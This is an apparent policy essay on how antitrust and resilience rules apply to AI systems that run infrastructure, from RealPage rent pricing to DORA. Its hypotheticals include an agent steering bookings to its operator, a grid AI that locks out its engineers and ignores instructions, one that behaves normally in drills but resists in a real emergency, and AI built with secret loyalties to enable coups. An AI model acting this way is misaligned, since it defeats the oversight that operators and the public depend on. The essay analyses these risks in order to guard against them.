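Detailed rules can also be too closely tied to past business practices to cover new ones. According to ICLE, nearly every duty in the DMA can be traced to a practice of one particular technology company. Many of those duties assume a gatekeeper that favours its own products, but an AI agent could become a gateway without selling anything else. It might send users to whichever shop pays the highest commission. A ban on self-preferencing would not cover this, but Neutral Inference's routing records would reveal it because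 they also cover commercial relationships with other firms.

Rules may also discourage new features. In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold its AI features and two others from EU users that year, blaming the DMA's interoperability duty. The AI features reached European iPhones only in spring 2025. Regulators cannot easily tell whether a company needs such a delay or is using it to put pressure on them. A rule for AI providers could reduce this problem by letting them test a feature in their own products for a short fixed period, perhaps 30 days, before they must give others access to it.

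A regulator may also come to serve the firms it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. In one example from common carriage, Congress put trucking under the railway regulator in 1935. For decades the regulator restricted the entry of new trucking firms, which protected the established ones and the railways. Large AI providers could likewise welcome audits and paperwork that smaller competitors cannot afford.

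The trucking rules did so much harm because a firm needed permission to enter the market. Neither AI proposal requires such permission, and a rule that covers only providers with many dependent customers would spare newcomers the paperwork. Publishing draft rules for comment also helps. The Commission did this with its measures for Google before adopting them, so rivals could object to terms they thought too weak and Google could object to terms it thought unworkable. Publishing drafts does not prevent lobbying, but it makes it easier to notice when a rule favours one company.

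The remaining objection is that firms will invest less if they have to share what they build. Both proposals are milder in this respect than the telephone-sharing rules of 1996, under which regulators set the price of access. A model provider could still set its own prices, as long as it treated similar customers alike.

That freedom protects investment, but it also leaves room for evasion. Suppose a provider charges every application, including its own, $8 per user per month for inference. Its own application sells for $10 and costs another $4 to run. On paper that application loses $2 per user, but the $8 stays within the company, while an outside developer with the same costs actually loses $2. A regulator could prevent this without setting the inference price, by requiring that the provider's own application be able to make a profit at the price outsiders pay.

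## When an AI system runs or holds the infrastructure

A regulator that orders an AI provider to treat outside developers fairly assumes that the provider is able to do so. Antitrust law assumes the same of anyone who controls a bottleneck, and it makes five other assumptions as well. The owner of a rail bridge satisfies all six:

1. There is a legal person to address. A court can summon the railway company.
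2. The conduct belongs to that person. If a signalman follows company policy and stops a rival's train, the company has stopped it.
3. The company can comply. It can let the train through the next morning.
4. Penalties change its incentives. If the fine is large enough, excluding rivals no longer pays.
5. The harm shows up in a market, for instance as higher fares.
6. There is time to act. The bridge will still matter when the court rules.

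How many of these survive when an AI system runs the bottleneck depends on what the system does and who can still control it.

### An agent that steers customers to its operator

Suppose an AI agent books travel for millions of people, and its operator also runs hotels. The engineers trained the agent to increase revenue per customer, and it did so by sending people to the operator's hotels, although nobody told it to favour them.

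The operator might argue that no employee chose to exclude rivals. This argument would probably fail in Europe, where the Court of Justice has long treated abuse as an objective concept, so a dominant firm can abuse its position without intending to. American courts also look mainly at effects. In the 2001 *Microsoft* case, the appeals court considered intent only to help it understand the conduct's likely effects. The operator trained the agent, profits from its choices and can see the booking figures, so a court could reasonably treat the steering as the operator's own conduct.

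Proof would be harder because a preference that emerges from training leaves no internal documents like the AT&T ones MCI could point to. The plaintiff would need records of the agent's choices and evidence of what managers did once they noticed the pattern. Evidence that managers saw the agent passing over better hotels and kept it running would be nearly as useful as an internal memo.

The operator can comply by retraining the agent, and the prospect of a fine can give it a reason to do so. Suppose the steering earns the operator €30 million a year for four years before an authority acts, or €120 million in all. If the operator's annual turnover is €2 billion, the largest possible EU fine is €200 million. The operator would then expect to profit from the steering only if it put the chance of that fine below 60%.

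### One system for many competitors

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software for setting apartment rents. It collected rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from competing landlords and used them to recommend rents to each one. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants the following January.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), each landlord had its own agreement with RealPage. The department treated these as the agreements that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires, so it did not need to show that the landlords had met and agreed on a rent. It alleged that the landlords knew the software would align their prices. Under Section 2, it also accused RealPage of monopolizing the software market, because other software makers could not compete without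 collecting the same confidential data.

In November 2025, RealPage accepted a proposed judgment with separate rules for running the software and for training it:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only public data and the landlord's own confidential data.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
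- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation.
- Any limit on rent increases must match the limit on decreases. Under the old rules, the department said, the software tended to push rents up.

RealPage had to follow these terms while it waited for the court to approve them. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the terms would last seven years, or four if the department decides it no longer needs to supervise the company. According to Newsday, RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing.

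Common Dreams quotes an anti-monopoly campaigner, Lee Hepner, who called the settlement a sham because competitors can also fix prices with public data. In a simple example, Building A lets 90 of its 100 flats at $2,000 a month and collects $180,000. If it cut the rent to $1,900, it would let 97 and collect $184,300, but six of the seven new tenants would come from Building B, which would lose $12,000. A program that maximises only Building A's income would cut the rent, while a system that sets rents for both buildings to maximise their combined income would not, because together they would lose $7,700. The system could calculate this without confidential data if both buildings' rents and vacancies were public.

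The settlement's rules on overrides and price limits partly answer this objection. But a plaintiff may still struggle to prove an unlawful agreement when competitors merely use the same system. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and the court held that the licences did not themselves restrain competition between the hotels.

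Penalties work against defendants like these, though slowly. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements of about $360 million between renters and dozens of landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) quotes a legal expert as saying this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. Several states are still pursuing RealPage, and the District of Columbia's trial, previously set for March 2027, has been delayed, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

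A shared system that allocates access is harder for antitrust law to address than one that recommends prices. Suppose one supplier's AI system assigns unloading times at warehouses to 40 competing trucking firms. Large fleets arrive late less often, so the system gives them most of the morning slots, and small firms lose the customers who want early deliveries. The supplier owns no trucks, so it is not favouring itself or monopolizing trucking, and the trucking firms did not agree to disadvantage anyone. Article 102 reaches further than American law here because it bars a dominant supplier from discriminating between equivalent customers in a way that distorts competition among them. The supplier would answer that a firm that often arrives late is not equivalent to one that arrives on time.

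The right to override the software helps landlords but would be of little use to the trucking firms. A landlord can reject a recommended rent without changing anyone else's, but a trucking firm can have an earlier slot only if another firm gives one up. Published criteria for assigning slots and a person with the authority to hear appeals would protect small firms more.

### A system its operator cannot replace or overrule

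Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, and the engineers who used to do this by hand have retired. The system follows every instruction, but the operator cannot switch it off without causing blackouts. Most antitrust tools still work. If the system keeps excluding power from a competitor's wind farm, a court can order the operator to accept that power, and the operator can instruct the system to do so. But the court cannot realistically order the operator to stop using the system, and selling the grid would only make a new owner dependent on it.

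If the system has locked the engineers out and ignores their instructions, a court order to the operator achieves nothing. In American law, being unable to comply is a defence to civil contempt, although courts are less willing to accept it when defendants caused the inability themselves. The AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot fine it. The operator could still owe damages for installing the system carelessly, but paying them would not restore anyone's access to the infrastructure.

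Penalties can do more before the operator loses control. Suppose an independent backup costs $20 million a year, and without one there is a 2% chance each year of a loss of control that would cost the operator $2 billion in damages. The expected cost is $40 million a year, so the backup is worth buying. But an operator with only $500 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected cost is $10 million a year and it has no financial reason to buy the backup. A legislature would have to require either the backup or insurance for the full $2 billion.

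The harm might not show up in a market either. The grid was already a monopoly, and if the system keeps supplying everyone at the usual price, no customer has overpaid and no rival has lost business. Yet nobody can now stop the system from cutting off a city. If it did, hospitals would have hours or days before their generators ran out of fuel, but even interim measures like those against Meta take months.

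| Assumption | Travel agent | Shared truck scheduling | Grid system that ignores its operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | Holds | Holds | The operator is one, but it has lost control |
| Attributable conduct | Holds, though evidence of motive is scarce | Uncertain without an agreement or a dominant supplier | Holds only for the decision to install and rely on the system |
| Ability to comply | Holds | Holds for the supplier, not for a single trucking firm | Fails |
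| Effective penalties | Holds if fines are large enough | Holds for the supplier | Fails once control is lost |
| Market harm | Holds | Holds, but may not fit a legal claim | May fail |
| Time to act | Holds for rivals that can survive the wait | Holds for trucking firms that can survive the wait | Fails |

### Market power and coercive power

The grid example involves coercive power, which is different from the market power that antitrust law measures. Coercive power lets its holder make people obey by threatening a harm they cannot avoid, such as a blackout. It becomes political power when the holder uses it to influence laws or elections. A company that makes 90% of the world's paper clips has a lot of market power but can coerce hardly anyone. A cloud company with a 5% market share could coerce a government if it held the only copy of the country's hospital records.

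*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review focused on human rights in the EU, describes how market power can turn into "private governance". The risk is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. The cloud company that holds the hospital records would meet these conditions whatever its market share. The conditions help identify dangerous dependence, but the review is narrative and does not measure them, so a legislator would still have to decide when a provider is too hard to replace.

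Some scholars argue that antitrust law was always meant to limit this kind of power. In the 1890 debates, Senator John Sherman compared control over the necessities of life to the power of a king. Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, argued that very large companies threatened democratic self-government as well as fair prices. Tim Wu revived that argument in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) that judging a platform by its prices misses the power it gains when competitors depend on it as infrastructure.

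The opposing view is that antitrust law protects only competition. Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that Congress had meant to protect consumer welfare, and that judges who also tried to protect small businesses or limit political influence would have no consistent way to weigh those aims against lower prices. American courts have mostly followed this approach since the late 1970s. Bork's historical claim is doubtful, since Sherman and other legislators plainly worried about power as well as prices. His practical objection is stronger, because judges can estimate how much a merger will raise prices but have no accepted way to measure how much political influence it will add. A government could also use such a vague standard to punish companies that criticise it.

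Brandeis and Khan describe a danger that is relevant to AI and that market shares may not reveal, but their main remedies spread power among owners. Those remedies help if the threat comes from the company that owns the AI system running the grid, but they do little if the system no longer obeys any owner.

### Two accounts of how AI could concentrate power

People could also lose control gradually, without any system disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI replaces people in enough of these roles, that need weakens. For example, a state has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed when most of its revenue comes from taxes on wages, but less reason when nearly all of it comes from a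 few AI companies.

In this account, competition is part of the problem, because a company that keeps people in charge of slow decisions may lose business to one that hands those decisions to AI. Antitrust enforcement that makes markets more competitive could therefore speed up the change. But people may resist more than this argument assumes. Voters could use AI systems that serve them to notice what was happening and organise against it. Oil states are the closest comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Many governments that live on oil revenue neglect their citizens, but Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it has kept them.

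*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do these jobs could remove that obstacle if they are loyal to one leader, if someone has secretly built loyalties into them, or if a small group has sole access to the most capable models. This requires AI that can replace much of an army or civil service, and institutions that adopt it without adequate checks. Critics can reasonably doubt the second condition, since armed forces test new equipment and rival officials have strong reasons to object, but officials under pressure from a foreign competitor might skip those checks.

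Having several suppliers would make sole access less likely. Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, but if a developer can build refusals into a model, it has some influence over what a government can do with the model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, raised this objection in 2026. Anthropic's contract terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A supporting memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation.

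Two courts reviewed parallel designations under different laws and reached opposite results. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for the fear in the memo (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The judge concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

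In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority considered future models as well as the deployed one, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber". The court also held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The dissenting judge thought the law covered only subversive and deceptive acts, and so did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its terms. CCIA, a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into security risks.

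The two courts' findings about control are compatible. A customer with its own copy of a model can keep running it without the developer, but depends on the developer for new versions. The Pentagon can test each new version before using it, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Every AI supplier has this influence over new versions, so under the majority's reasoning the government could designate almost any supplier whose restrictions it disliked.

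Antitrust law would hardly have applied to the dispute, because Anthropic was not dominant and Hegseth had told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors. The designation required no proof of market power or bad intent, which makes this kind of tool quick to use but also easy to abuse, as the California ruling suggests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted in November that the court would probably agree.

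### An outage without misconduct

Dependence can do serious damage even when nobody abuses it. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted thousands of services for much of the day. Customers of Lloyds, a British bank, had trouble reaching their accounts, and the messaging services Snapchat and Signal failed for many users.

Amazon traced the fault to software that automatically updates the internet addresses of one of its databases. Two copies of an updating program were running at once. The slower one overwrote a new list of addresses with an old list, and the other then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up. That left the database with no address, so other programs could not find it. The automated system could not repair the error, so engineers had to restore the database by hand, which took about three hours. Other services that relied on it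 took until the afternoon to recover.

No antitrust rule would have prevented this outage. Amazon was not dominant, had excluded nobody and had every reason to avoid the fault. Separating its cloud business from its retail business would have left the same software running in the same data centres. The engineers could end the outage because they still had access to the system and knew how it worked. The operator of the grid system that had locked out its engineers would have neither the access nor the knowledge.

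### Rules for critical suppliers

The EU has begun to regulate this kind of dependence directly in the financial sector. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to assess whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier, and to have an exit plan for any supplier that supports a critical function. European supervisors also designate the suppliers that matter most to the financial system, based partly on how hard they would be to replace. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

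A supplier can be designated even if it is not dominant and has done nothing wrong. Supervisors can inspect it, demand information and recommend changes. They can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate with an inspection, for up to six months. They cannot force it to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national regulators can tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is weak if the banks have no other supplier to switch to, which is why the exit plans matter.

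The UK's critical third parties regime, also in force since January 2025, gives regulators more direct power. They can make binding rules for designated suppliers and order them to take particular steps. These suppliers must identify what their own services depend on, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents. But the regime covers only suppliers that the Treasury designates, and the Treasury had designated none when Amazon's cloud failed.

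Both regimes would suit the grid better than antitrust law does, because they apply before any misconduct occurs. But they cover only suppliers to the financial system, so a legislature would have to write similar rules for electricity, ports and hospitals. They also mostly depend on the supplier being a company that can answer questions and change its behaviour. If the AI system stops obeying, the only part of either regime that still helps is whatever exit plan the operator prepared beforehand.

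### Antitrust ideas as design rules

Several antitrust remedies can help prevent problems if legislators or buyers build them into the infrastructure from the start. Narechania and Sitaraman favour rules of this kind for AI because court cases are slow and deal with one company at a time.

Under separate ownership of layers, a company that supplies a model is barred from also owning, for example, the data centre or the grid it controls. Like a forced sale, this removes the motive for favouritism. It also lets more than one organisation stop the system, since the data centre's owner could cut its power even if the model's supplier did nothing. But each separate owner can also refuse service, which is the risk the Pentagon saw in Anthropic. Separation would not help the small trucking firms, because their scheduling supplier owns no trucks.

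A narrower option is to limit a company's lines of business. In 1906, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that a railway with its own coal mine could not deny wagons to competing mines. In 1909, the Supreme Court weakened the rule by letting railways carry the goods of mining companies in which they owned shares. A similar limit could stop the operator of an AI travel agent from owning hotels, and it would have to cover shareholdings too. The operator could then no longer steer customers to its own hotels, but, as under a ban on self-preferencing, it could still steer them to hotels that pay it commissions.

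Interoperability lets customers connect a different system without rebuilding everything around it. If a power grid's sensors and switches use published standards, the operator can invite several companies to offer a replacement. Standards don't ensure that a good replacement exists, though. They may also let a faulty or hostile system control more equipment, so the operator should approve each connection separately.

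Using several suppliers limits the damage when one fails, but only if they fail independently. Suppose each of two AI services is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or almost nine hours. If their failures are unrelated, they will be down together for about half a minute a year. If they share a cloud, and that cloud causes half of each service's downtime, they will be down together for more than four hours. Marciniak warns that a wide choice of models can hide this shared dependence. Models from different suppliers may also make similar mistakes if their training data is similar. A grid operator should therefore check what its backup AI runs on and how it was trained, as well as who sells it.

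A tested way to run without an AI system helps most when the danger is that the operator cannot replace or overrule it. A power grid's operator, for example, could run the grid without its main AI system for a day every three months, using a simpler program and trained staff. If the first drill took 12 hours to restore normal service and hospitals could manage for only eight, the operator would learn that its plan does not work while it could still hire staff or buy equipment. The drills cost money and cause some disruption, and they would not stop a supplier from favouring its own business. They could also give false reassurance if the system behaved normally during the drill but resisted in a real emergency. The switches that transfer control should therefore be physical, and the system should be unable to disable them.
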